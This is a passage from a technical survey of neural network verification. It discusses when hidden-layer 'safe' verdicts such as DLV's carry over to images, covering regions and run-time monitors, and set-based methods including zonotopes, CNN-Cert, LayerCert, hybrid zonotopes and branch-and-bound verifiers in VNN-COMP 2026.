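Björklund and colleagues tested this on convolutional networks with 32 × 32 images. A square or rectangular patch of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels could take any colours while the rest of the image stayed fixed. The goal was to find, within ten minutes, an inner approximation with at least 90% of the preimage's volume or an outer one with at most 110%. On traffic signs, PREMAP2 reached the goal for 70% of the inner and 94% of the outer approximations, compared with 36% and 89% for its predecessor, PREMAP. Many of the outer approximations were trivial because nearly every patch left the class unchanged, so the whole input region was already close enough to the preimage.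 Among the harder ones, PREMAP2 reached the goal for half and PREMAP for none.

These experiments concern preimages of an output class, not of a hidden activation. To apply the method to a hidden activation, one could cut the network after layer k and require the output to lie in a small box around the activation, as in the example above. The box is necessary because the preimage of a single activation usually has no volume, which makes a target of 90% or 110% meaningless. Even with a box, the preimage would be tiny compared with the input region, so the trivial cases that raised the completion rate would disappear. The input would also have more dimensions, since a 6 × 6 patch of colour pixels has 108 varying numbers, whereas a full image has 3,072. It is therefore an open question whether the method can settle hidden counterexamples for whole images.

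### How much of its input a layer preserves

How large a preimage is depends on how much information the layers discard. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this for nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. For each convolutional layer, they took the small patch of values that the filters read at one position, computed the layer's output there, and fitted a linear decoder to reconstruct the patch from the output. They fitted it on patches from 40,000 images and tested it on another 8,000. Their score is

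R² = 1 − (mean squared error of the reconstruction) / (variance of the patches),

so 1 is a perfect reconstruction and 0 is no better than always guessing the average patch.

In seven of the nine networks, including VGG16, the first layer scored close to 1.0 and the last scored only 0.1 to 0.4, counting only layers with filters larger than 1 × 1. In MobileNetV2, the score fell only from 0.99 to 0.66, and in EfficientNet-B0, the last layer scored 0.79, up from 0.49 in the layer before.

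A score near 1 means that the output almost determines the patch. Changing a few output values arbitrarily will then usually give an activation that no input produces, as with the 32 filters and nine pixels in DLV's MNIST network. A low score means that quite different patches can give similar outputs. A solver is then more likely to find a matching input, but that input may be far from the original unless the search is restricted to nearby inputs. Early layers should therefore produce more counterexamples that match no input, and later layers more that match only distant inputs. This is a prediction, since nobody has counted the two kinds in DLV's or Conv-Reluplex's results.

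The scores are also a limited guide to preimages of whole images. Spiridonov and colleagues reconstruct a layer's input rather than the original image, and they use the output at only one position. With 3 × 3 filters, each input value away from the edge enters nine overlapping patches, so the full feature map may preserve much more information than one position. A stronger decoder can also recover more than a linear one, so the scores are lower bounds on what can be recovered.

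The number of independent directions in which the input patches vary, relative to the number of output channels, predicts the score better than depth alone. Four layers of ResNet50 with identical shapes scored 0.52, 0.85, 0.52 and 0.38, and the layer that scored 0.85 had the least varied input for its size. The score also depends on the training task. The last convolutional layer of VGG16 scored 0.98 after training on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 but 0.75 after training on the hundred classes of CIFAR-100. The same hidden layer can therefore nearly determine its input in one network and leave considerable freedom in another with the same design.

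## What a safe verdict at a hidden layer implies

What a "safe" verdict at a hidden layer proves about images depends on which activations the region contains and whether the search could have missed any.

### When the verdict carries over to images

By the chain of implications between layers, a "safe" verdict for the region ηₖ proves local robustness on the input region η₀ under two conditions:

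- ηₖ is a covering region, so it contains the activation of every input in η₀.
- The verdict has no gaps, so it holds for every activation in ηₖ and not just for grid points.

The same principle appears in *Solution-aware vs global ReLU selection* (2025), for sets that include all the values a network's units can take near an input.

A safe verdict without gaps always proves that every input whose activation lies in ηₖ gets the class of x. Those inputs may include all of η₀, part of it, or little more than x itself. If ηₖ leaves out half of the activations, the network may still be robust on η₀, but the verdict doesn't prove it.

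### A unit held fixed

The two-unit network, with h1 = max(0, x) and h2 = max(0, −x), shows what happens when the region is not covering. Let x = 0.2, so the activation is (0.2, 0), and let the input region be [−0.8, 1.2]. The network predicts class B if h2 exceeds 0.5 and class A otherwise.

Suppose a verifier varies h1 and holds h2 at its original value of 0. Inputs in the region give h1 every value from 0 to 1.2, so the verifier checks the line segment from (0, 0) to (1.2, 0). Every point on this segment gives class A because h2 is 0. This is true for all real values of h1, so a finer grid would return the same verdict.

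But x = −0.6 produces (0, 0.6), which gives class B. Every other input below −0.5 also gives class B, and together these inputs make up 15% of the input region. The segment contains the activations of the inputs from 0 to 1.2 but of no negative input, so the verdict is a correct proof for only the [0, 1.2] part of the input region [−0.8, 1.2].

A covering box would also have to let h2 range from 0 to 0.8. That box would contain (0, 0.6), so a check without gaps could no longer return "safe". DLV's selection rule does not favour h2, because the two values, 0.2 and 0, are equally far from their average of 0.1. Holding h2 at zero means assuming that a ReLU that is off for the original input stays off for every neighbouring input.

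### DLV's regions in a convolutional network

DLV also varies selected units and holds the others fixed. Huang and colleagues do not examine whether such a region can meet their region condition, Definition 6, so the argument here is an inference from their formulas.

In DLV's MNIST network, layer 1 is apparently a convolution, layer 2 its ReLU, and layer 3 the second convolution. The step from layer 1 to layer 2 causes no difficulty, because each layer 1 unit feeds only one ReLU. But a layer 2 unit away from the edge of its feature map feeds 288 units of layer 3, just as a pixel feeds 288 units of layer 1.

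DLV selects at most one unit at layer 3 for each unit it selected at layer 2. Suppose it selected 40 units at layer 2. Changing just one of them changes 288 units at layer 3, unless some weights are exactly zero, but at most 40 units can vary within the layer 3 region. The resulting activation therefore lies outside the region, and the condition fails.

Huang and colleagues write that a suitable region always exists and that DLV can find it by gradually enlarging the box, which is true if every unit may vary. But if the unselected units stay fixed, widening the intervals of the selected ones never brings the missing activations into the region. To contain them, a region would have to let up to 40 × 288 = 11,520 of the layer's 18,432 units vary. At three values per unit, a grid over 11,520 units would have about 10^5,496 points.

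Their formula for the region lists intervals only for the selected units, so it can also be read as leaving the others free to take any value. This reading fits their experiment with points in the plane, where they state that the region for units 17 and 19 meets the condition, although moving the input point would normally change the other 18 units too.

On this reading, the region is easy to cover, but the search leaves some inputs unchecked. For each combination of selected values, DLV classifies only the one input that Z3 returns, and other inputs can share those values. In the two-unit network, every input from −0.8 to 0 gives h1 = 0, but the network assigns x = −0.1 to class A and x = −0.6 to class B. The class DLV finds therefore depends on which input Z3 returns.

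For two-dimensional inputs, the gaps do not undermine the verdict as long as the values of two units determine both coordinates of the input. On MNIST, the selected units would have to determine 784 pixels, which takes at least 784 independent units, and DLV's highest limit there was 450. A "safe" verdict on the image networks therefore fails one of the two conditions. If the unselected units are fixed, the region does not meet the covering condition, and if they are free, the search does not examine the whole region.

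### The MNIST run with 40 dimensions

Huang and colleagues report that for most MNIST images DLV found a class change within 100 dimensional changes at layer 1, and for some within 30. With a limit of 40 changes, DLV returned "safe" for some images for all k ≥ 1, but Huang and colleagues don't say how many.

The forty dimensions form eight features of five dimensions each, so a single path tries 8 × 242 = 1,936 manipulations at layer 1. The safe verdict rules out a class change at each activation that DLV visited and matched to an image. DLV reached these activations by changing the units with the most extreme values, in steps of 1 and in one order.

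It leaves much more open:

- A class change may lie between grid points.
- The same 40 units have 3⁴⁰, or about 1.2 × 10¹⁹, joint settings, nearly all of which the search skipped.
- The other 21,592 units of the layer may matter. The class changes that DLV found with higher limits suggest that they often do.
- Z3 may have failed to find an input for an activation that some image does produce.
- The region covers no set of nearby images. With only 40 units free to vary, it excludes the activation of any image in which just one pixel away from the edge has changed.

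The last point means that, with the other units fixed, the verdict does not prove robustness for any radius above zero, however small.

"For all k ≥ 1" is a weaker claim than it sounds. It includes the output layer, where an activation is a list of ten class scores. If the region there contained the scores of every nearby image, and the correct class led throughout, that single check would prove robustness. But the chain of covering regions breaks at the second convolution, so the output region may not contain all those scores. The same limitation applies to the street sign that DLV reported safe on VGG16 with 20,000 dimensions.

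### The judgement of Liu and colleagues

Liu and colleagues trust a "safe" verdict from the original DLV only when the search tree is minimal, which they say means that the tree effectively covers all branches of the network.

Their judgement addresses gaps but assumes covering. They describe DLV as computing an over-approximated reachable set at each layer, starting from the full input set. Such a set contains every activation that the inputs can produce, but a region with most of its units fixed does not. For DLV's image networks, minimality would therefore be necessary but not sufficient.

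DLV also has a simplified teaching version, which handles "safe" verdicts differently. It first computes lower and upper bounds for every unit in every layer, so its regions do cover all the values the units can reach. It then samples each unit separately, moving up and down from the original value. Because the resulting tree of samples may not be minimal, the program returns "holds" only if the bounds on the output already satisfy the property. Otherwise it returns "violated", even if it has found no counterexample.

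The two-unit network shows why that precaution is needed. The bounds are [0, 1.2] for h1 and [0, 0.8] for h2, so h2 might exceed 0.5 and the program does not report "holds". Sampling one unit at a time from (0.2, 0) reaches (0.2, 0.6), which is a spurious counterexample. It never reaches the real counterexample (0, 0.6), which the input x = −0.6 produces. A "safe" verdict based on sampling this layer alone would therefore have been wrong. In this version, every proof comes from the bounds, and the search is used only to find failures.

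### Verifying the last layers and monitoring the rest

A hidden-layer proof can still be useful when nobody can show in advance that its region covers the inputs. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks*, verify only the layers near the output and check the covering condition while the system runs. (This is Chung-Hao Huang, not the Huang of DLV.)

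The network reads camera images from a car and outputs the next waypoint and the car's orientation. The goal is to prove statements such as "if the road bends strongly to the right, the output never steers strongly to the left". The network is too large to verify as a whole, and nobody can write "the road bends to the right" as a formula over pixels.

One approach is to cut the network at a layer l close to the output and treat that layer's activation as the input of a much smaller network. The whole network is safe if no activation in a set S leads to an undesired output and S contains the activation of every possible image. The first requirement is again the no-gaps condition, and the second is the covering condition. The remaining layers consist of ReLUs and batch normalisation, which rescales values, so an exact solver can search S without leaving gaps.

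Finding a good S is harder. Cheng and colleagues build it from data. They run the training images through the network and record the smallest and largest value of each unit, so a unit whose values run from −0.1 to 0.6 gets the interval [−0.1, 0.6]. They found that if they instead let every pixel range from 0 to 1 and computed bounds layer by layer, verification always produced counterexamples far from anything a camera would record, such as images without texture.

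A new image may produce an activation outside these intervals, where the proof does not apply. A run-time monitor checks every image and raises a warning when this happens. If the monitor raises no warning, the activation lies in S, and the proof shows that no activation in S leads to the undesired output.

A monitor makes even the segment in the two-unit network usable. The proof covers h1 from 0 to 1.2 with h2 = 0. The input x = −0.6 gives h2 = 0.6, so the monitor warns that the proof doesn't apply. A monitor would not make DLV's regions on MNIST usable, because it would require more than 21,000 units to keep their exact values and would therefore warn about almost every image.

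Cheng and colleagues do not report how often a monitor based on recorded intervals would warn, but we can roughly bound the rate. If the n recorded images and the new one are independent draws from the same source, the probability that a given unit's value on the new image falls outside its recorded interval is at most 2/(n + 1). With 100 units and 10,000 recorded images, the chance of any warning is at most about 2%. Frames from one drive resemble each other, so the rate on a new road could be much higher.

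Separate intervals can also be too loose to prove anything. If two neighbouring units both range from 0 to 1 but always have similar values, the box still contains the combination (0, 1). Cheng and colleagues therefore sometimes also record the smallest and largest difference between adjacent units, and the monitor checks these bounds too.

### The input property characterizer

Cheng and colleagues express "the road bends to the right" by training a second, small network, called an input property characterizer. People label images according to whether the property holds, and the characterizer learns to predict the label from the activation at layer l. The solver then looks for an activation in S that the characterizer classifies as having the property and for which the main network gives the undesired output. If none exists, this proves the statement, provided the characterizer is always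 right.

The characterizer will sometimes be wrong about whether a road bends. Answering "yes" for a straight road only makes the proof cover more images than it needs to, but answering "no" for a road that bends leaves that image out of the proof. Let γ be the probability that an image has the property and the characterizer misses it. Cheng and colleagues then claim the result only with probability 1 − γ, and only if the network's output is safe for every training image that the characterizer misses.

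The guarantee can look stronger than it is, because γ is a fraction of all images, not just those with the property. Suppose 10% of images show a right bend and the characterizer misses 5% of those. Then γ is 0.5% and the guarantee is 99.5%, but the proof does not cover one in twenty of the right-bend images. The probability also depends on where the images come from, so it gives no protection against an attacker who looks for images that the characterizer gets wrong.

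Cheng and colleagues tested the method on a network developed by Audi, using data from one segment of the A9 motorway in Germany that covered different weather and lanes. They proved that if the monitor raises no warning, the network never suggests steering to the far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight on a right bend, and they suspect that the problem lies in the network itself.

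For other properties, the method failed earlier. A characterizer for vehicles in adjacent lanes did little better than chance. The proposed explanation is that layers near the output discard information irrelevant to the output. Late layers are small enough to verify, but they may no longer contain the information that the specification refers to.

### Recent ways to secure the covering condition

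A designer can build the network so that a known region is certain to cover every output of a hidden layer. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, split a robot's controller into a large model that interprets images and instructions and a small module that chooses the action. The large model passes between 12 and 128 numbers to the small module, and a tanh function keeps each number between −1 and 1. The box with those bounds therefore contains everything the large model can output, so no monitor has to check that the outputs stay inside it.

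The small module, which has only two layers of 32 units, also reads distance or position sensors directly, and the safety rules refer to those readings. Corsi and colleagues look for sensor readings at which the module takes no unsafe action, whatever the large model passes on. Where they can't certify this, a run-time shield replaces unsafe actions. In their experiments, the shielded robots committed no safety violations. The certificate is statistical and guarantees, with a chosen probability, that at most a small share of the certified region is unsafe. The approach works only for rules that a few sensor readings can express, which excludes properties such as "this picture shows a stop sign".

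For image classifiers, one can instead prove covering separately for each set of inputs. In *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks*, Das, Ugare and colleagues (2026) study "templates", which are boxes at a hidden layer that a verifier has already proved safe. For a new set of altered images, the verifier computes a box that contains all their activations at that layer. If this box lies inside a template, the proof is complete and the verifier can skip the remaining layers.

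In the two-unit network, the box with h1 up to 2 and h2 up to 0.5 is a valid template for class A. Inputs from −0.4 to 1 produce activations within [0, 1] × [0, 0.4], which is inside the box, so the safe verdict applies to them too. Inputs from −0.8 to 1.2 produce h2 values up to 0.8, which exceeds the box's limit, so the template cannot verify that whole range.

Templates save time only if a few of them can contain many sets of images. Das and colleagues attribute the difficulty of building such templates to ReLUs whose input can be either negative or positive within a box. A template has to allow for every such ReLU in all the sets it contains. Each one loosens the bounds in later layers, and with enough of them the template can no longer be proved safe. Their tool, FastCert, chooses which layers get templates and drops templates where they are unlikely to help. It was on average 1.13 times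 as fast as the earlier template method when verifying changes to a few pixels.

Other recent work starts from the region and identifies which inputs belong to it. *Prophecy* (2025) infers patterns of unit values at a layer that provably lead to one class, and each pattern defines the inputs for which that class is guaranteed. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) places a decoder that generates images from a few numbers in front of a driving network, then verifies ranges of those numbers. Such a proof covers the images the decoder can generate, so its value on the road depends on how closely those images match what the camera records.

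Verification can also be done while the system runs. The monitor in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) computes an over-approximation of the states a controlled system can reach from its current state and verifies the safety conditions over that set. The case study is a satellite rendezvous. Later work by DLV's developers contains nothing comparable for the tool's hidden regions.

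### What each verdict permits

Even a perfect local verdict covers only one input, one region and one class of change. For example, a proof for changes of at most 0.1 per pixel does not cover a small rotation, which can turn a black pixel at an edge white. The proofs of Cheng and colleagues are not limited to one input, but they hold only for images that pass the monitor.

| Verdict | Layer | Condition | Permitted conclusion |
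|---|---|---|---|
| Safe with respect to manipulations | k | None | The activations that the search classified keep the class |
| Safe with respect to manipulations | k | The steps are minimal and cover the region | The network is safe at layer k |
| Safe | k | The region is not covering | Only inputs whose activations lie in the region keep the class |
| Safe | k | The region is covering | The network is locally robust on the input region |
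| Safe | 0 | None | The network is locally robust on the input region |
| No undesired output in the recorded intervals | Near the output | The monitor is silent and the characterizer is perfect | No image with the property leads to the undesired output |
| No undesired output in the recorded intervals | Near the output | The monitor is silent and the characterizer misses images with probability γ | The same, with probability 1 − γ over images like those in the data |

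## Carrying a whole set of inputs through the layers

DLV starts from a region around one hidden activation, and that region may leave out the activations of nearby images. A verifier can avoid this by starting from the set of all permitted images. It computes a set that contains every activation those images can produce at layer 1, uses that set to compute one for layer 2, and continues to the output. Each set therefore meets the covering condition.

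Carrying a whole set of inputs through the layers is the other common meaning of layer-by-layer verification. This method checks robustness only at the output layer, where the set contains every combination of class scores that the permitted images can produce. If the original class has the highest score throughout that set, the network is locally robust. The set at layer 5 might show that a unit stays between 0.3 and 0.9 for every permitted image, but that bound alone does not determine whether the class can change.

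Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, in *AI2*, took this approach from abstract interpretation, a theory for proving properties of programs without running them on every input. If φₖ is the function that layer k computes and S is the set before it, the set S′ after it must satisfy

φₖ(S) ⊆ S′.

DLV's region condition has the same form, but here every unit may vary, so a verifier can always meet the condition. S′ may also contain activations that no image produces, because the exact set is usually too complicated to store. The more of these extra activations S′ contains, the less likely the proof is to succeed.

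### Interval and triangle bounds

The earlier two-unit network, with x in [−1, 1], now assigns class B only if h1 + h2 exceeds 1.5. The true sum never exceeds 1, so every input gets class A.

Interval bounds record only the smallest and largest possible value of each unit. Here, both h1 and h2 lie in [0, 1], so adding the upper bounds gives h1 + h2 ≤ 2, which is too weak to prove that the sum stays below 1.5. Each interval is exact, since each unit can reach 1, but combining them as if the units were independent includes the unreachable activation (1, 1).

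The triangle relaxation keeps track of how each unit depends on x. If the value z before a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the relaxation uses the same upper bound on the output h as PREMAP2, a straight line from 0 at z = l to u at z = u, and adds the lower bounds h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These three lines form a triangle that contains the ReLU's graph over this range. With l = −1 and u = 1, the upper bounds are again h1 ≤ (x + 1)/2 and h2 ≤ (1 − x)/2. Adding them cancels x and gives h1 + h2 ≤ 1, which proves that every input gets class A.

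The triangles still allow some unreachable activations, such as (0.5, 0.5) at x = 0. Suppose the network predicted class B only when both units exceeded 0.4. At least one unit is zero for every input, so no input would get class B, but the triangle bounds could not prove it. The verifier would have to return "unknown" rather than "unsafe", because "unsafe" requires an actual input that changes the class.

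### How looseness passes to later layers

In a deep network, l and u come from bounds on the earlier layers. Suppose those bounds gave a valid but loose range of [−2, 2] for the value before each ReLU. The upper edges would become h1 ≤ (x + 2)/2 and h2 ≤ (2 − x)/2, which give h1 + h2 ≤ 2. The triangle relaxation would then fail too, although neither the network nor its inputs had changed. The area of the triangle is |l|·u/2, so doubling both limits makes it four times as large.

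Later weights can magnify the error. If we add a unit v = max(0, h1 + h2 − 1.5), its true value is zero for every input in [−1, 1], but its interval upper bound is 0.5. The verifier therefore has to treat the ReLU as possibly active, even though it is always off. If the next layer multiplies v by 10, the upper bound there is 5, while the true value is still 0.

### Zonotopes and pooling in AI2

A zonotope is a set that describes all its coordinates with shared variables. Gehr and colleagues illustrate the benefit with the four points (0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3) and (2, 2) and the linear map y1 = 2x1 − x2, y2 = x2. They want to prove that y1 is at least −2. The smallest box around the points has x1 in [0, 2] and x2 in [1, 3], so it only gives y1 ≥ −3. Their zonotope is

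(x1, x2) = (1 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₂, 2 + 0.5ε₁ + 0.5ε₃),

with each ε between −1 and 1. Because ε₁ appears in both coordinates, part of it cancels in 2x1 − x2, which leaves 0.5ε₁ + ε₂ − 0.5ε₃. This is never below −2, so the property holds. A general polyhedron gives the true minimum, −1, but AI2 took several days with polyhedra even on the smallest networks in the experiments.

A convolution is a linear map, so AI2 can pass a zonotope through it exactly. For a ReLU, AI2 cuts the zonotope into the part where the input is negative and the part where it is not, sets the unit to zero in the negative part, and encloses both results in a new zonotope. For max-pooling over a 2 × 2 window, AI2 considers four cases, one for each value that might be the largest, keeps the largest value in each case, and joins the four results. Cutting and joining both add activations that no image produces. AI2 can limit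 this by keeping several zonotopes separate, which takes longer.

Gehr and colleagues tested AI2 on convolutional networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10, each with four convolutional, two max-pooling and three fully connected layers. The permitted images are made by brightening any pixels that are already within δ of full brightness, each by its own amount. One handwritten 8 has 84 such pixels at δ = 0.085, which gives more than 10¹¹⁵⁴ possible images in 64-bit arithmetic. AI2 took at most 1.5 minutes per property on the MNIST network and at most an hour on the CIFAR-10 network.

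The type of set mattered a lot. On the MNIST network, AI2 proved no property with δ of 0.025 or more using boxes, but it proved 80% of those at 0.025 and 0.045 using zonotopes. It also handled larger networks than Reluplex. On a fully connected network with six layers of 200 units, AI2 proved 57 of 60 properties using up to 64 zonotopes at a time, and Reluplex proved three, with a limit of one hour per property.

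### CNN-Cert and the structure of convolutions

Boopathy, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-Cert*, place each nonlinear operation between two linear functions and substitute these functions back through the layers until only the input x remains. The scores f(x) then satisfy

A_L ∗ x + B_L ≤ f(x) ≤ A_U ∗ x + B_U,

where ∗ is a convolution. Substituting through a convolutional layer gives another convolution, so CNN-Cert never has to write out the layer's large, mostly empty matrix. For max-pooling, it derives the two linear functions from the ranges of the values in the window.

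The linear bounds make it easy to find the highest and lowest scores of each class over all inputs within a distance ε of the original. If the lowest score of the original class is above the highest score of every other class, ε is a certified radius. CNN-Cert repeats the calculation with larger and smaller values of ε to find the largest radius it can certify.

Boopathy and colleagues reported speed-ups of up to 17 times over Fast-Lin, 11 times over CROWN and 366 times over a method based on dual linear programs. Fast-Lin and CROWN use similar linear bounds but treat convolutions as fully connected layers. The 366-fold speed-up was on an MNIST network with 8,680 hidden units, where the average time fell from 853 seconds to 2.3 seconds. In the detailed results for purely convolutional networks, the largest speed-up was 10.5 times over Fast-Lin but only 5.2 times over a version of Fast-Lin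 that skips zero weights, so much of the gain came from avoiding multiplication by zero. These figures are now mainly of historical interest, because current CROWN-based tools handle convolutions directly and run on graphics processors.

Their running-time formulas also show that the method's advantage over a fully connected treatment is proportional to (r/(km))⁴, for images r pixels wide, filters k pixels wide and a network of m layers. The advantage therefore grows with image size and shrinks with depth.

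The certified radii were small on larger networks. For a seven-layer network on Tiny ImageNet, the average L∞ radius was 0.0003 and took about an hour and a half to compute. If pixel values span a range of 1, one grey level is about 0.004, so a radius of 0.0003 contains no other 8-bit image.

A small certified radius does not show that a network is fragile. On a LeNet-style MNIST network, Boopathy and colleagues certified an average radius of 0.012 with pooling and 0.027 without it. But their attacks needed a larger change to fool the network with pooling (0.17, compared with 0.12 without it). Loose pooling bounds may explain part of the difference in certified radius, although an uncertified estimate of robustness was also lower with pooling.

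### LayerCert and exact linear pieces

A verifier can avoid loose bounds by dividing the inputs into pieces on which the network is exactly linear. Within a piece, every ReLU stays on or stays off, so the class boundary is straight and a solver can calculate its distance from the original input. The two-unit network has one piece above x = 0 and one below. If the original input is x = 0.2, the boundary in the upper piece is 1.3 away, at 1.5, and the boundary in the lower piece is 1.7 away, at −1.5, so the maximum safe radius is 1.3.

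GeoCert, an algorithm from 2019, explores these pieces in order of distance. It stops when the next piece is further away than the nearest class boundary it has found, or than the radius it has to verify. For each piece, it solves optimisation problems to find the distance to every neighbouring piece, using constraints from all the ReLUs in the network.

*Hierarchical Verification for Adversarial Robustness* (Lim, Urtasun and Yumer, 2020) uses the order of the layers to reduce this work. The ReLUs in the first layer divide the input space along straight boundaries, and those in each later layer divide the resulting pieces further. The paper's algorithm, LayerCert, starts with the large first-layer pieces and explores a piece only when it is the nearest one left. The optimisation problems for a first-layer piece need constraints only from first-layer ReLUs, and LayerCert never computes the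 distance to the same piece twice.

With the same measure of distance, the basic version of LayerCert provably never solves more optimisation problems than GeoCert, and each problem it solves corresponds to a different GeoCert problem with at least as many constraints. LayerCert can also compute interval bounds over a large piece, and skip that piece and all the smaller pieces inside it if the bounds show that it contains no class boundary within the radius. It can use CROWN to rule out part of the input space before the search begins.

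The table gives averages over 100 MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, for L∞ distance.

| Fully connected network | GeoCert | Basic LayerCert | LayerCert with both kinds of bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 layers of 20 units | 3,298 problems, 212 s | 1,618 problems, 63 s | 613 problems, 23 s |
| 5 layers of 20 units | 82 problems, 9.5 s | 44 problems, 3.4 s | 30 problems, 2.1 s |
| 3 layers of 50 units | 1,567 problems, 410 s | 3,132 problems, 240 s | 1,844 problems, 128 s |

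LayerCert solved more problems than GeoCert in the last row, but this doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to searches that finish. Every method in that row reached the 30-minute limit on at least one image, and a faster method can solve more problems before it runs out of time.

LayerCert's pieces consist of real inputs, so it never produces a spurious counterexample. But the number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of ReLUs. The method can handle convolutions in principle, but Lim and colleagues tested it only on fully connected networks with at most 50 units per layer.

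### Hybrid zonotopes for convolutional networks

Ordinary zonotopes are convex, so one that contains both arms of the L-shaped set in the two-unit network must also contain points between them. *Efficient Reachability Analysis for Convolutional Neural Networks Using Hybrid Zonotopes* (Zhang and Xu, 2025) uses hybrid zonotopes, which add variables that can only be −1 or 1. One such variable can select the arm, so a hybrid zonotope represents the L exactly. It could therefore prove that the two units never both exceed 0.4, which the triangle bounds could not.

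Each exact ReLU makes the set more complicated, so the method uses exact sets for some ReLUs and triangles for others. If the value before a ReLU ranges from l < 0 to u > 0, the method treats the ReLU exactly only when |l|/u and u/|l| are both greater than γ, a parameter between 0 and 1. For an input range of −0.1 to 2, |l|/u is 0.05, so the method will probably use a triangle, which adds little error because its area is only 0.1.

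Zhang and Xu convert convolutional and pooling layers into equivalent fully connected ones. They then remove units that have little influence on the next layer and add an interval to cover the error. The resulting set contains every possible output, and it contains only those outputs when no units are removed and γ = 0.

They tested two convolutional MNIST networks on 1,000 images. The perturbation let every pixel above a brightness threshold take any value in a range near black. For comparison, they ran α-CROWN, which tightens CROWN's linear bounds. For the smallest perturbation, both methods verified 86.2% of images on the smaller network and 86.5% on the larger one. For the largest perturbation, the more exact hybrid zonotopes verified 68.8% of images on the larger network, compared with 66.7% for α-CROWN, but took 3.6 seconds on average instead of α-CROWN's 0.66.

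Zhang and Xu's CIFAR-10 network has four convolutional layers, with up to 32,768 units each, and two fully connected layers. Computing its output set took 3.19 seconds on average for pixel changes of 0.001 or 0.01. They describe a 90% reduction in units in every layer, but for changes of 0.01 the last hidden layer kept 269 of its 512 units. The reduction across the whole network was about 94%. The computation time shows that the method can process a network of this size, but they do not report how many CIFAR-10 images they verified, so it is unclear whether the sets are tight enough to prove robustness.

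### Branch and bound in current verifiers

Most leading verifiers combine fast bounds with splitting, which is called branch and bound. When the bounds are inconclusive, the verifier divides the problem in two and computes new bounds for each half. In the two-unit network, even interval bounds suffice after a split at x = 0. For x in [−1, 0], h1 is 0 and h2 is at most 1. For x in [0, 1], h2 is 0 and h1 is at most 1. The sum is therefore at most 1 in both halves, which proves that every input gets class A.

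A verifier can split the range of an input, as ReluVal does, or split a ReLU into its on and off states, as PREMAP2 does. Splitting inputs works well when there are few of them. An image has thousands of pixels, so verifiers of image classifiers usually split ReLUs. In the worst case, the number of branches doubles with each uncertain ReLU, so tighter bounds are valuable.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) lists α,β-CROWN as the winner. This tool propagates linear bounds through the layers on a graphics processor. When a ReLU's input z could be either negative or positive, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound on its output h. The tool adjusts these slopes to tighten the bounds at the hidden layers and the output together. When it splits a ReLU into active and inactive cases, it builds each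 case's condition directly into the bound calculation. It also adds constraints that exclude unreachable combinations of values, and it can use an exact solver for smaller networks.

Other tools combine the same methods differently. PyRAT, which came third, uses zonotopes and splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ones. NeuralSAT, in fourth place, learns from failed branches, as modern logic solvers do. NNV, in fifth, first samples inputs in search of a counterexample, then computes increasingly precise sets until it finds a proof or runs out of time. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, came ninth of thirteen. It runs an attack and then computes CROWN and α-CROWN bounds without splitting.

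Eleven teams took part, compared with the eight that Kaulen and colleagues counted in 2025. The convolutional networks in the 2026 benchmarks are far larger than those in early verification papers:

- VGG16, with 138 million parameters and perturbations that range from a single pixel to all 150,528 input values
- residual networks for CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, with 17 or 19 convolutional layers and a limit of 100 seconds per problem
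- a simplified object detector based on YOLOv2, and traffic-sign networks whose weights are mostly limited to −1 and 1

Tools did not have to attempt every benchmark, and a place on this list does not mean that any tool solved all the problems. CORA and Bright, for example, did not enter the benchmarks for VGG16, object detection or traffic signs. The benchmark on certified training gives a better idea of the limits. It uses convolutional networks trained to be easy to verify, but α,β-CROWN, which had 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness properties, ran out of time on 2,994, or about 5%.

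The hardest of these networks classified 85.4% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. For pixel changes of up to 2/255, the tool proved that 60.3% of the images were both correctly classified and robust, and it timed out on another 14.3%, so the true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. For changes of up to 8/255, the certified share was at most 35.5%, and the networks' ordinary accuracy was below 58%. Networks of this size can be verified, but the ones that allow it lose a lot of accuracy at larger radii.

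A proof also depends on the verifier's own code. Vibecheck's developers built the tool, which came second, in two months with the coding assistant Claude Code. Ladner and colleagues include benchmarks that can expose false proofs from any tool. One encodes 100 logic puzzles as networks. The organisers know in advance that half have a solution, so a verifier that returns "holds" for one of those is wrong.

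### Comparison with a DLV-style search

Set-based methods differ from DLV mainly in that their proofs cover every real-valued input in the chosen region, including all combinations of pixel changes, whereas DLV's "safe" verdict covers the activations it visited while changing selected units in steps. Gehr and colleagues also raised this issue, noting that DLV's guarantee requires minimal manipulations and that it is unclear how to obtain them.

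| | DLV at a hidden layer | Bounds without splitting | Branch and bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbations covered | Selected units, in fixed steps | All inputs in the region | All inputs in the region |
| Positive verdict | The visited activations keep the class | The network is locally robust | The network is locally robust |
| Otherwise | An input with a different class | Usually "unknown" | A counterexample, or "unknown" at the time limit |
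| Computation | Exponential in the size of a feature | Polynomial in the size of the network for linear bounds | Exponential in the number of uncertain ReLUs at worst |

DLV took one to two minutes per MNIST image on a network with 40,192 ReLUs, and CNN-Cert took 17 seconds on one with 34,720 hidden units. These times are not directly comparable, because the networks and computers differ, and because DLV mostly found misclassified images while CNN-Cert certified a radius.

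When DLV finds a failure, it has the advantage of returning an input that anybody can check. Bounds alone rarely provide one, so current verifiers often run an attack first and try to prove robustness only if the attack fails. This gives them checkable failures without relying on a grid for the proof.

One could also use set-based methods to answer DLV's original question about a hidden layer. The verifier would cut the network after layer k and propagate DLV's region through the remaining layers to the output. For DLV's MNIST setting with 150 selected units, a successful proof would cover all 3¹⁵⁰ grid points and every point between them, so minimality would no longer matter. The proof would still not establish robustness for images, because DLV's region is not covering.

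## Whether deeper layers are more fragile than the input

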